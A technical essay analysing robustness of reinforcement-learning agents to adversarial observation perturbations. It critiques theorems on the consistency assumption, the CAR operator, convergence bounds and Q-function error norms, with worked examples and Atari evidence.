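The factor (ℒ − ℒ′)Q\* is the shortfall in value between the best action in the next state and the action π′ takes there, so it is never negative. The sum adds up these shortfalls, with discounting, along the path that π′ takes under attack. Therefore no policy can beat π under attack from any state, and the Bellman-optimal policy is an optimal robust policy.

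One can get the same result without the operator. For any policy π, with π\* as the Bellman-optimal policy and V\* as its value without an attack,

$$V^{\pi\circ\nu^*(\pi)}(s)\;\le\;V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;V^*(s)\;=\;V^{\pi^*\circ\nu^*(\pi^*)}(s)$$

The first inequality holds because the attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, and the second because π\* is the best policy without an attack. Both hold in every SA-MDP whose permitted set includes the true state. Only the equality needs the consistency assumption. Under that assumption, π\* picks an optimal action for the true state whatever the attacker shows, so the attack does not reduce its value.

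The theorem is therefore correct, but it follows almost directly from its assumption. A reader who doubts that one policy can be optimal with and without an attack has more reason to question the assumption than the proof.

The short argument also covers agents that remember past observations, whereas the longer proof compares π\* only with policies that apply a fixed rule to the current observation. The inequalities hold even if the attacker changes its rule over time, since no sequence of permitted observations can make π\* choose badly. Since π\* can be deterministic, an agent in such a game does not need to randomise. Randomising did help in the ring of three states, but the assumption fails there because the agent should move on from S1 and stay in S2.

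### A broader claim that fails

Li and colleagues also state, without assuming consistency, that whenever an optimal robust policy exists, its Q-function under attack is a fixed point of the CAR operator. This is not true in general. A counterexample is the game with Start, Good and Bad, changed slightly so that going left in Bad gives a reward of 0.1. The discount factor is still 0.9, and the attacker can show any state in place of any other.

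Always going right is still an optimal robust policy. To be sure of collecting any of the new reward, an agent would have to go left sometimes no matter which state it saw. It would then sometimes go left in Start too, which would lose it far more than 0.1. Under attack, the always-right policy has Q-values of 4.74 for right and 3.84 for left in Start, and 4.26 for right and 4.36 for left in Bad.

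However, the CAR operator evaluates an agent that is greedy on these Q-values, not the always-right policy, and the greedy agent goes left when it sees Bad. The attacker therefore shows Bad in Start, which lowers the value of Start from 4.74 to 3.84. Since the operator changes the Q-function, the Q-function is not a fixed point. The error in the proof is swapping the agent's maximum and the attacker's minimum, which is not valid in general. The main theorem is unaffected because its proof does not use this claim.

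### Why applying the operator repeatedly may not lead to Q\*

The Bellman operator is a contraction, meaning that when it is applied to two Q-functions, the largest difference between the results is at most γ times the largest difference between the originals. It therefore has only one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any starting Q-function. Li and colleagues prove that the CAR operator is not a contraction.

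Their counterexample uses functions on a continuous range of states, but two states are enough to show the idea. In this example, the attacker can show state s as state o. Two Q-functions, Q₁ and Q₂, both give A a value of 20 and B a value of 10 at s. At o, Q₁ gives A a value of 2 and B a value of 1, and Q₂ swaps these values. An agent using Q₁ plays A in s whether it sees s or o, and gets 20. An agent using Q₂ plays B in s when the attacker shows it o, and gets 10. The two functions never differ by more than 1, but with γ = 0.9, the operator's results for an action that leads to s differ by 9. The small change in Q-values at o flips the greedy action, and the resulting loss depends on the values at the true state, which can be arbitrarily far apart.

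With a fixed policy this cannot happen, because the action taken on each observation doesn't depend on Q, so the worst-case equation behind WocaR-DQN converges. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly shows that, for a fixed policy, the worst-case operator is a contraction when attackers alter the agent's actions instead of its observations.

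Without a contraction, Q\* may not be the only fixed point of the CAR operator, even when the consistency assumption holds. Consider a game with two states, X and Y, in which the attacker can show either one as the other. Action A pays 1 and moves the agent to the other state. Action B ends the game, and pays 0 in X and 5 in Y. With γ = 0.9, always playing A is worth 10, so A is the only optimal action in both states and the assumption holds. Yet the CAR operator leaves both of these Q-functions unchanged:

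| Q-function | A in X | B in X | A in Y | B in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\* | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Another fixed point | 1.9 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

An agent that is greedy on the lower row plays A when it sees X and B when it sees Y. When the agent is in X, the attacker shows it Y, so it plays B and ends the game with nothing. When the agent is in Y, the attacker shows it X, so it plays A, which has value 1 in the table. The operator therefore gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for A in X and 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 for A in Y, which match the table.

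The low values sustain themselves. Continuing has a low estimated value, so the agent prefers to take the 5 in Y. The attacker exploits this by making X look like Y, which in turn makes the value of continuing low. Applying the operator repeatedly from this point would never reveal that always playing A is worth 10 under the same attack.

CAR-DQN, the training method that Li and colleagues later built, penalises the error of the ordinary Bellman operator, which has only one fixed point. In other settings, though, training can fail to find a good solution that exists. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* that another kind of worst-case training can get stuck at poor policies even in a very simple ISA-MDP.

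### What the convergence bound guarantees

Li and colleagues do prove a weaker form of convergence for smooth environments, where nearby states have similar rewards and similar transition probabilities. For any action, the reward changes by at most L_r times the distance between two states, and the transition probabilities change by at most L_P times that distance, adding up the changes over all possible next states. Start from a bounded Q-function Q₀ and apply the CAR operator k times to get Q_k. If the consistency assumption holds, or if the attacker is the restricted one of the ISA-MDP, then

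$$\|Q_k-Q^*\|_\infty\;\le\;\gamma^k\big(\|Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty+D\big)+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,L$$

$$L=L_r+\gamma\,C\,L_P,\qquad C=\max\left\{\max|Q_0|,\ \frac{\max|r|}{1-\gamma}\right\}$$

‖·‖∞ denotes the infinity norm, which here is the largest error over all states and actions. D is twice the maximum change in Q₀ within the radius. The term with γ^k shrinks toward zero as the operator is applied repeatedly, but the last term does not depend on k, so it remains.

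This leftover error comes from the intermediate Q-functions. Under the assumption, the attacker cannot change the greedy action of Q\*, but it may be able to change that of Q₁ or Q₂. In a smooth environment, each of these functions changes by at most Lε between the true state and a permitted observation. The best action at the observation can therefore be at most 2Lε worse than the best action at the true state, because its own value may be up to Lε lower there and the other action's value up to Lε higher. Each application of the operator shrinks the earlier error by a factor of γ but can add up to 2Lεγ of new error. Over many applications, the total approaches 2Lεγ/(1 − γ).

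The bound guarantees that the Q-functions end up within some distance of Q\*, but not that they converge to a single function. If that distance is less than half the gap in value between the best and next-best actions in every state, the greedy policy is Bellman-optimal, and under the consistency assumption it is also robust. Otherwise the agent may rank some actions wrongly.

The distance can be very large. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, Q₀ is zero everywhere, and both L_r and L_P are 1. Then C and L are both 100, and the leftover error is 19,800ε. At a radius of 1/255 this is about 78, and the largest possible Q-value is 100. The radius would have to be below about 0.00005 to bring the error under 1. The long horizon increases the error in two places, because 1/(1 − γ) appears in the last term and again inside C.

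The game with X and Y is consistent with the bound for the same reason. Ending the game gives a reward 5 higher in Y than in X, and the attacker can swap the two, so Lε is at least 5 and the leftover error is at least 18 × 5 = 90. The second fixed point is never more than 9 away from Q\*.

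## How often does the consistency assumption hold?

In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues grant that the assumption may seem implausible but argue that very few states violate it. In a conference talk the same year, they called the assumption "mild" and the set of violating states "nearly empty". They base this claim on a theorem about where violations can occur.

Let T be the set of states where two or more actions tie for best. Let D be the set of states where Q\* jumps and the optimal action changes with it. The theorem places every violating state within ε of one of these two sets:

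$$\{s : B^*_\epsilon(s)\ne B_\epsilon(s)\}\;\subseteq\;(T\cup D)+B_\epsilon$$

To see why, suppose the attacker can show ŝ in place of s, and the best action is A at s but B at ŝ. Somewhere on the line from s to ŝ, A stops being best. If the Q-values change continuously, A ties with another action at that point. Otherwise, the change can happen where the Q-values jump. Either way, the point is within ε of s because it lies between s and ŝ.

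This argument works only if the state space has no gaps, but the theorem does not include that condition. The line game with positions 1, 2, 8 and 9 has no ties or jumps, yet at a radius of 6 the assumption fails at 2 and 8. The theorem is correct if the state space contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Li and colleagues then argue that T is nearly empty in most complex tasks and that D contains only rare, special points. They conclude that the states that violate the assumption have a volume of about ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions. For the Atari screen, d is 7,056, so this volume would be extremely small.

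### Ties usually form a boundary

Li and colleagues prove in an appendix that the ε^d rate is correct when Q\* is continuous and there are finitely many ties. Each tie then affects only the states in a small box around it. If every pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, the possible screens fill a cube of volume 1. At a radius of 1/255, the box around one tie has a volume of (2/255)^7056, which is less than 10^−14,856.

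But ties usually form a boundary, such as a curve in a plane or a surface in ordinary space, rather than isolated points. Suppose Q\* is continuous, and action A is best in one region and B in another. Every path from the first region to the second must then cross a tie. In two or more dimensions there are infinitely many separate paths, so a finite number of points cannot lie on all of them.

One example is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where A is best if the first coordinate is below 0.5 and B is best if it is above. The states within ε of the boundary have a first coordinate between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε, so they make up a fraction 2ε of the volume for any d. When ε = 1/255, this is 0.78 percent, which is small but far larger than 10^−14,856.

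An example that Li and colleagues use to prove a different theorem behaves the same way. An agent stands at a position s between −1 and 1. Stepping right earns a reward proportional to s, and stepping left earns the negative of that reward. Right is best when s is positive, left is best when s is negative, and the two tie at 0. The assumption fails within ε of 0, which is a fraction ε of the line. If we add a second coordinate that affects nothing, such as the colour of the sky, the single tie becomes a line of ties, and the fraction is still ε, not of order ε².

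A slanted boundary can expose a much larger share of states to attack. Suppose action A is best when the average brightness of an 84 × 84 image is below 0.5, and B is best when it is above. An attacker who brightens or darkens every pixel by 1/255 shifts the average by the same amount, about 0.0039. If each pixel's brightness is random and uniform, the average over 7,056 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.0034, so the attacker can push it across the boundary in about 75 percent of images. In this example, the exposed share grows with the number of dimensions.

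Almost all of those images look like television static, and no game shows them. Volume weights every possible image equally, so it is a poor measure of how often a real agent is exposed.

### One best action everywhere

Under the assumption, two states must have the same optimal actions if a chain of steps no longer than ε links them, as in the line game without gaps. In a connected space, such a chain links every pair of states, so all states must have the same optimal actions.

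The attacker can change all pixels at once, so a chain of 255 steps of 1/255 is enough to turn any image into any other, even a black screen into a white one. If every possible image counted as a state, the assumption would require the same action to be best in all of them. The assumption cannot hold in that form for Pong, where the player has to move up in some states and down in others.

The same reasoning limits where the ε^d rate applies. Removing a finite number of points from a cube of two or more dimensions leaves the rest connected. If Q\* is continuous and those points are the only ties, a single action must be best everywhere else, and by continuity it is also among the best at the ties. So the proof of the ε^d rate covers only problems in which an agent can ignore its observations and always take the same action, which means no attack on those observations could matter. These conclusions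 follow directly from the definitions and do not come from a published critique.

### Ties that protect the agent

A wide band of ties can make an agent safe, even though every tie is a possible source of trouble under the theorem. Suppose position runs from 0 to 1. Only A is optimal below 0.4, only B is optimal above 0.6, and both are optimal in between. The attacker can shift the observed position by at most the radius, 0.05. An agent that plays A when it observes a position below 0.5, and B otherwise, always acts optimally, because the observed position stays below 0.45 when only A is optimal and above 0.55 when only B is.

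The consistency assumption fails in this example because the set of optimal actions changes at 0.4 and at 0.6. But the agent needs only a weaker condition, that every observation has at least one action that is optimal in all the true states from which the attacker could produce it. An agent that picks such an action loses nothing under attack. If some observation has no such action, any agent can lose something in at least one state. On a line like this one, the condition holds if the two regions are separated by a band at least 2ε wide where the actions tie.

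Games may well contain such bands. In Pong, the choice of move matters little while the ball is far from the agent's paddle, since the agent has time to correct a poor one. If several moves lead to the same points at the same times, they tie exactly, and these ties fill whole regions. This counts against the claim that ties are nearly absent in complex tasks, but it helps Li and colleagues' conclusion.

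### How far the ISA-MDP avoids the problem

The chain argument does not apply to the ISA-MDP, whose attacker must stop at the boundary, but the difficulty returns when one applies the ISA-MDP's guarantee to an ordinary attacker. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues use the theorem on exceptional states, with the same ε^d estimate, to argue that the ISA-MDP suits any scenario in which researchers use the SA-MDP. But with a boundary of ties, the two models differ on a share of states closer to ε than to ε^d. A later paper by Li and colleagues, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, defines the robust optimisation problem entirely within the ISA-MDP, so its results also depend on how much the excluded observations matter.

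### Small volume, frequent visits

An agent's policy affects which states it visits, so it may reach exposed states, where an attacker can mislead it, more often than it would by moving at random. For example, a track 1 unit wide might have forks where the agent must pass a post on the left if it is left of centre and on the right if it is right of centre. If the attack radius is 1/255 and the agent arrives at a random position, the attacker can mislead it at 0.78 percent of forks. Over 100 independent forks, the chance that the agent is exposed at least once is 54 percent. If the best route runs down the middle of the track, the agent is exposed at every fork, although the volume of exposed states is the same.

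An attacker can also keep an agent in the exposed region. In the earlier example, a walker heads for the nearer end of a line from −1 to 1. Suppose a step right from s earns s, a step left earns −s, and each step covers 0.003. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a start at 0.0015, the Bellman-optimal agent walks right and collects a discounted return of 28.8.

With a radius of 1/255, or about 0.0039, the attacker can show this agent −0.0015. The agent steps left, loses 0.0015 and arrives at −0.0015. The attacker then shows it 0.0015, so it steps right, loses another 0.0015 and returns to where it started. The attacker can repeat this forever, which gives a return of −0.15. The agent then stays in the exposed band the whole time, although the band covers only 0.39 percent of the line.

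An agent that always went right would earn the full 28.8 from the same start, whatever the attacker showed it, but it would do badly from the far left. The Bellman-optimal policy is therefore not an optimal robust policy here, even though the exposed band is tiny and Q\* is continuous.

### What a mistake near a tie costs

When two actions are nearly tied in value, the wrong one is almost as good as the right one. This gives a guarantee for smooth problems that does not require the consistency assumption. The derivation uses a kind of smoothness that Li and colleagues study, but it is not their result.

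Suppose each action's optimal Q-value is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between two states. The true state is s, where a is best, and the attacker shows ŝ, where â is best. The agent takes â. Then

$$Q^*(s,\hat a)\;\ge\;Q^*(\hat s,\hat a)-L\epsilon\;\ge\;Q^*(\hat s,a)-L\epsilon\;\ge\;Q^*(s,a)-2L\epsilon$$

The first and last steps follow from the Lipschitz condition, and the middle step holds because â is the best action at ŝ. One misled action therefore lowers the expected return by at most 2Lε, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

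It may be misled again, of course. Its total loss is the expected discounted sum of these shortfalls along the path it takes under attack:

$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi^*\circ\nu}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,\hat a_t)\big)\right]\le\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, ε = 1/255 and L = 1, the bound is 0.78. No policy's value under attack can exceed V\*, so the Bellman-optimal policy is also within 0.78 of the best possible value under attack in every state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so a loss of 0.78 may be acceptable.

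The bound resembles the leftover error in the convergence result for the CAR operator, but it limits the loss in return rather than the error in a Q-function, and it holds against any attacker within the radius.

A step in the sum adds to the loss only when the attacker makes the agent take a suboptimal action. If such steps make up a discounted share f of the path the agent follows under attack, the bound on the loss becomes 2Lεf/(1 − γ). For the trapped walker, f is 1, so the bound stays the same.

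### How smooth is smooth enough?

L = 1 is a strong condition because it would make an action's value nearly the same on every screen. Distance is the largest change in any one pixel, so no two screens are more than 1 apart. An action's value could therefore differ by at most 1 between any two screens, on a scale where values can reach 100.

The guarantee quickly becomes useless as L grows. The smoothness constants L_r and L_P from Li and colleagues' convergence result also limit L. If both are 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, L can be as high as 100, as before, and the bound on the loss rises from 0.78 to 78. For the walker on the line, L is about 96.5 and the bound is about 76, while the actual loss is 29.

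The paper's definition of smoothness is also more restrictive than it seems. The paper motivates this definition with control tasks whose transitions follow physical laws, but the definition compares the transition probabilities from two nearby states by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the physics is deterministic, two states that lead to different next states have no overlap, so this total is 2 however close the states are, and no finite L_P works. Adding a little randomness to the transitions helps, but if the next position is uniform over a range of width 0.01, L_P can still be as high as 200.

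Deterministic physics can be smooth in another way. If one step, under any action, multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most K, and γK is below 1, then Q\* is Lipschitz with L = L_r/(1 − γK). The walker has K = 1, because each of its two steps shifts nearby positions by the same amount. With γ = 0.99, the formula applies only if K is below about 1.01, so it gives no guarantee when a bounce or a stumble pushes nearby states apart faster than that, step after step.

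### Cliffs, bridges and rare rewards

At a cliff edge, L does not exist. In the track example, suppose that passing the post on the correct side is worth 100, and passing it on the wrong side sends the agent over an edge and is worth 0. Just left of centre, left is worth 100 and right is worth 0, and these values swap just right of centre. However small the attack radius, an agent close enough to the centre loses 100 if the attacker misleads it once.

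Making the edge slightly gradual does not help much. If the value falls by 100 over a width of 0.001, then L is 100,000 and the bound on the loss is over 78,000, far more than the largest possible loss.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrow bridge to show that the same attack can do far more damage in some states than in others. Where many nearby states lead to similar futures, an attacker can remove nearly all the information in an observation and the agent can still recover. The same corruption on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. If another route is only slightly worse, the agent should take it. If every successful trip has to cross the bridge, no policy can do well against that attack, even though the bridge may be a tiny part of the map.

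Sparse rewards cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues point out that in many tasks with rare rewards, Q\* is continuous almost everywhere, so the states where it jumps have zero total volume. But the volume of the states within ε of a jump need not be as small as order ε^d. For example, the layer within ε of a flat surface is 2ε thick, so its volume is proportional to ε.

A bound on the loss is also less useful when rewards are rare, because the total return is small. Suppose an agent can earn a single reward of 1, at the end, by choosing the correct one of two doors. If the correct door depends on which side of a line the agent is on, one misled choice loses the whole reward. Even if the values changed smoothly enough for L to be 1, a guarantee that the loss is at most 0.78 would still allow the agent to lose most of its return.

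### What the Atari frames show

Li and colleagues also support the assumption with pairs of frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, one original and one altered by an attacker, marked to show how the ball, cars or trucks are moving. The objects are in the same places in both frames, so the best action is the same, even where the network's action changes.

These pictures are examples, so they don't measure how often the best action stays the same. The attacker was also looking for images that would mislead a network, not for two game positions that look alike but call for different moves. The pictures show that a network can fail on an image whose meaning has not changed, but they can't show how close the nearest truly ambiguous image is.

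It is also unclear what Q\* means for most altered frames. The game usually could not produce an image with thousands of pixels shifted up or down by one grey level, so it has no rule for what happens next from that image. The natural reading is that the image still represents the original position. Two positions can then be confused only if they need different moves and their real frames can be altered into the same image. Those frames would have to be within 2ε of each other in every pixel, which is two grey levels when ε is 1/255.

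This makes the assumption much more plausible for Atari than the volume argument does. Real frames have gaps between them. When the ball in Pong moves, some pixels change from the background's brightness to the ball's, or only part of the way if the screen has been shrunk. If the ball is 100 levels brighter than the background, a shift that uncovers a quarter of a pixel changes that pixel by about 25 levels. An attacker who can change each pixel by only one level cannot hide that change. The chain from one frame to another breaks, so different frames can have different best actions.

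The theory assumes that the agent observes the full state when nobody attacks, but a single frame can be ambiguous even then. Li and colleagues gave their agents one frame at a time, and a still image does not generally show which way the ball is going, which is why their pictures need the markings. If the best move depends on the direction, two positions can look identical and need different actions even at a radius of zero.

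In Pong this evidently does not matter much, and test results are better evidence of that than the pictures. Li and colleagues tested a version of SA-DQN, trained with guaranteed output bounds, that scored the maximum of 21.0 without an attack and had an action certification rate of 1.000 for attacks of size 1/255. One policy can therefore get the top score in Pong with or without an attack of this size, even if the consistency assumption fails for some frames.

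The same method had a rate of 1.000 in Freeway but scored 30.0, while another agent scored 34.0. This leaves open whether full robustness requires a lower score in Freeway. In Pong, the ordinary DQN's score of −21.0 at the same radius cannot be due to a conflict in the game, since another network of the same kind avoids that score.

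## If the optimal policy is already robust, why do trained Q-networks fail?

An ordinary DQN trains toward Q\*, so in a game where the consistency assumption holds, it would be robust if it reached Q\*. But a network has a limited number of weights and trains for a limited number of steps, so the learned function Q is only close to Q\*. In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues argue that robustness depends on how that closeness is measured. Ordinary training makes the error small on average, and a Q-function can have a tiny average error while being badly wrong somewhere near every state.

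### Measuring the distance from Q\*

The p-norms are a family of ways to measure the total error. The 1-norm adds up the absolute errors over all states and actions. For larger p, one raises each error to the power p before adding and then takes the p-th root of the total, which gives large errors more weight:

$$\|f\|_p=\Big(\int_{\mathcal S}\sum_a |f(s,a)|^p\,ds\Big)^{1/p},\qquad \|f\|_\infty=\max_{s,a}|f(s,a)|$$

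Here f is the error Q − Q\*, and the integral replaces a sum when the states are continuous. As p grows, the p-norm approaches the infinity norm, which measures only the largest error. Suppose one Q-function has errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another has errors of 0, 0, 0 and 8. Both have a 1-norm of 8. Their 2-norms are 4 and 8, and their infinity norms are 2 and 8.

### A Q-function full of notches

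Li and colleagues make their case with the earlier walk between −1 and 1, where a step right from s earns s and a step left earns −s. If each step covers 0.01, except that the walker stops at the ends, and γ is 0.9, all optimal values lie between 0 and 10.

Suppose a Q-function equals Q\* except in 20 notches, spaced 0.1 apart along the line, where the value of the correct action is too low by 20. Each notch is 0.0001 wide. Inside a notch, the correct action has a lower value than the wrong one, so a greedy agent steps the wrong way. The notches have a total length of 0.002 on a line of length 2, so they cover 0.1 percent of the states. The 1-norm of the error is 20 × 0.0001 × 20 = 0.04.

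But every state is within 0.1 of a notch on the same side of 0. An attacker with a radius of 0.1 can show the agent that notch at every step and make it walk the wrong way. An agent that starts at 0.505 gets a discounted return of 5.9 without an attack and −4.2 with one.

By contrast, an agent whose Q-function has an error of at most 0.05 everywhere can choose the wrong direction only between −0.05 and 0.05. At a positive state s, the optimal value of moving right exceeds that of moving left by more than 2s, and errors of 0.05 in both values can close a gap of at most 0.1. The same argument holds for negative states with the directions reversed. An attacker with a radius of 0.1 can therefore mislead the agent only between −0.15 and 0.15.

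| | Notched Q-function | Error at most 0.05 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm of the error | 0.04 | up to 0.2 |
| Largest error | 20 | 0.05 |
| States with a wrong action, no attack | 0.1% | up to 5% |
| States where an attacker can mislead the agent | practically 100% | up to 15% |
| Return from 0.505, no attack | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Return from 0.505 under attack | −4.2 | 5.9 |

The notched function can have the smaller error in the 1-norm, and it picks the wrong action in fewer states. Even without an attacker, though, it fails somewhat more often than expected from the 0.1 percent figure, because about 1 percent of starting points lead the agent into a notch, where it steps back and forth forever.

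By the general theorem, no finite p rules out such functions. The notched function has a 2-norm error of 0.89, but making the notches 10,000 times narrower reduces it to 0.009. The infinity norm stays at 20 however narrow they are. A smaller attack radius doesn't help either. For a radius of 0.01, ten times as many notches, each a tenth as wide, again give a 1-norm of 0.04.

Even Q\* leaves the states between −0.1 and 0.1 exposed at a radius of 0.1, because the correct action changes at 0. This band has width 2ε, and reducing the Q-function's error doesn't remove it. The example therefore violates the consistency assumption, although it is meant to explain why agents fail when that assumption holds. We can make the assumption hold at a radius of 0.1 by removing the states closer to 0 than 0.1 and putting a wall at each edge of the gap. The Q-function with an error of at most 0.05 then has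 no exposed states, but the notched one is as fragile as before.

### When does a small Bellman error mean a small distance?

Q\* is unknown, so training cannot directly minimize a network's distance from it and reduces the Bellman error instead. Li and colleagues call the Bellman equation stable for a given pair of norms if, whenever the Bellman error in the first norm is small enough, the distance from Q\* in the second norm is at most a constant times that error.

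In the infinity norm this always holds, and the proof is short. Write 𝒯 for the Bellman operator, which leaves Q\* unchanged and multiplies the largest difference between two Q-functions by at most γ:

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\|Q-\mathcal TQ\|_\infty+\|\mathcal TQ-\mathcal TQ^*\|_\infty\le\|Q-\mathcal TQ\|_\infty+\gamma\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty$$

Rearranging gives

$$\|Q-Q^*\|_\infty\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\mathcal TQ-Q\|_\infty$$

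On the walk, the factor is 10, so a Bellman error of at most 0.005 everywhere guarantees a distance of at most 0.05. The Atari experiments use γ = 0.99, which makes the factor 100, so the same guarantee would require a Bellman error ten times smaller.

A small 1-norm of the Bellman error gives no such guarantee. Li and colleagues use a similar walk with steps of 0.1 and add a narrow bump to the value of one action. The Bellman error is then nonzero only at the bump and at the two places from which one step leads into it. With a bump of height 1 and width 0.0001, and γ = 0.9, the 1-norm of the Bellman error is at most 2.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00028, but the largest distance from Q\* is still 1. Narrowing the bump further can make the 1-norm arbitrarily small without changing that distance.

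The notched function would also look nearly perfect by this measure. Its absolute Bellman error averages only about 0.01 over all states and both actions.

The stability theorem covers some finite values of p, but they can be large. Suppose each step on the walk lands at random within an interval 0.01 wide. The theorem's conditions then require p to be at least about 57 when γ is 0.9, and about 600 when γ is 0.99. With p that large, the norm depends almost entirely on the largest errors. If the steps are deterministic, as in the original walk, the proof works only for the infinity norm.

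### Errors where the agent never goes

A DQN's objective weights each Bellman error by how often the agent visits that state and takes that action. Li and colleagues extend their analysis to this case by multiplying each error by the visit density of its state-action pair. The weighted 1-norm, which a DQN minimises, again gives no guarantee. The weighted infinity norm gives one, but the constant becomes 1/(d(1 − γ)), where d is the lowest visit density.

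That constant can make the guarantee useless. If the agent on the walk visits all states and both actions evenly, d is 0.25 and the constant is 40, so a weighted error of 0.001 means the distance from Q\* is at most 0.04. If the agent visits some stretch a thousand times less often, the bound for the same error rises to 40, even though no optimal value is above 10.

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that d is above zero in practice because the agent sometimes explores at random. Random exploration ensures that the agent tries every action in the states it reaches, but it may never reach some states. Even if every density is positive, the densities may come arbitrarily close to zero.

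The 2024 paper also proves that the guarantee fails when the agent visits only isolated points. If the walker always starts at 0.005 and takes steps of exactly 0.01, it can visit only a few hundred points. A Q-function could be right at all of them and off by 1,000 everywhere else, and the weighted Bellman error would still be zero in every norm, including the infinity norm. An attacker could exploit those errors by showing the agent a point between the ones it visits.

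Atari games resemble this case. The agent trains on frames that the game produces, but the attacker shows it altered frames that the game never produces. A low Bellman error on the real frames does not limit the Q-values of the altered ones unless something else links the two. CAR-DQN links them by also penalising errors on altered frames. Li and colleagues' infinity-norm agents trained this way, but the 1-norm and 2-norm agents they were compared with did not, so it is hard to credit the norm alone for the infinity-norm agents' robustness.

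### Does training produce such functions?

The norm theorem shows that fragile Q-functions with a small average error exist, but not that training finds them. The notches don't look like something a network would learn. To fall by 20 and recover within a width of 0.0001, a network's output would need a slope of at least 400,000. Ordinary training would also have many chances to remove the notches. In a million transitions drawn evenly from the walk, about 500 would involve the correct action inside a notch, each with an error of around 20.

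But when images have thousands of pixels, a network's errors can be rare and still lie close to almost every input, even if they don't form thin spikes. Suppose a network errs only on 84 × 84 images whose average brightness is above 0.5103, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each pixel is random and uniform, about 0.13 percent of images are that bright. An attacker who can brighten every pixel by 4/255 can push about 94 percent of images above the threshold, but at 1/255 the share is only about 3 percent. Real game screens are nothing like random static, so these percentages don't apply to them directly.

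The best evidence that training itself tends to produce fragile solutions comes from classification, which is easier to analyse mathematically. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer networks trained by gradient flow, a version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under certain assumptions about the data, training converges to a network that small changes to the input can fool. This happens even if the network is made wider, and even though robust networks exist that classify the same data correctly.

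The reason is that, among the networks that fit the data, training in this setting tends toward those that separate the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of the weights. In a linear classifier, such a margin also keeps the data far from the decision boundary, which should make the classifier robust. In a two-layer network, the data can have a wide margin relative to the weights and still lie close to the boundary, and increasing that margin can even bring the data closer to it.

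*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a related result for data that falls into clusters. The same tendency that protects the network from harmful overfitting also makes it fragile. A DQN that plays well and collapses under attack fits this pattern, but the theorems don't automatically carry over from classifiers to Q-networks, because a classifier has fixed labels while a Q-network's targets move as it learns. For policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, Li and colleagues' later paper on policy optimisation reports that standard training tends to settle on fragile policies even though a robust optimum exists.

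### Steep networks and fragile features

A simpler explanation is that the network's output changes too quickly with its input. Suppose changing any one pixel from black to white alters the network's preference for "up" over "down" by only 0.1. If the effects add up, an attacker who changes all 7,056 pixels by 1/255 of that range can shift the preference by 7,056 × 0.1/255 = 2.8.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) treats finding the most damaging small change to an observation as computing the policy network's local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change near that observation. Capping this rate for the whole network limits how much an attack can change the output on any image, including those not seen in training. Computing the exact constant is intractable for large networks, so designers cap an upper bound instead.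 This bound may be loose, which forces the network's output to change more slowly than necessary.

A strict limit on a network's slope prevents the notches on the walk, as does a small infinity-norm error. But smoothness doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that gives every screen the same Q-values is perfectly smooth and useless. A Q-function with a small infinity-norm error must be nearly correct, but it can be steep wherever Q\* is.

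Another possible explanation is that the network relies on patterns in the image that an attacker can easily change, which researchers call non-robust features. Suppose one corner of the screen is one grey level brighter whenever "up" is the best move. A network that uses the corner may predict reward better, but an attacker with a radius of 1/255 can create or remove the signal. The network could still have correct Q-values on every real screen, so measuring its average or largest error on those screens would not reveal the weakness.

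Robust training seems to move non-robust features more than it removes them. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined agents trained with the SA-DQN penalty and found that these features persisted, concentrated in smaller, separate parts of the screen and in different places from those in ordinary agents. The agents' sensitivity also jumped more from one state to the next. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared the smallest changes that fool ordinary and adversarially trained Atari agents. The changes that fooled adversarially trained agents were concentrated at lower spatial frequencies, meaning they varied more gradually across the screen.

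Both results count against the idea that robust training simply brings the network close to Q\* everywhere. They don't contradict a guarantee within the training radius, because an agent can be robust to perturbations within that radius and still be sensitive to slightly larger ones.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that deep policies remained vulnerable even with few inputs and a fully observable environment, which suggests that image inputs are not the only cause of these failures. The result is only indirect evidence about altered pixels, because the adversary acted inside the environment and produced unusual but genuine observations.

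### When the policy itself is fragile

An agent without a neural network can fail too, although the explanations above all attribute failure to the network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* gives the example of an agent in a small grid that learned its optimal policy without function approximation. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by one square kept it from reaching its goal. The paper therefore treats a fragile network and a fragile policy as two problems that need separate remedies.

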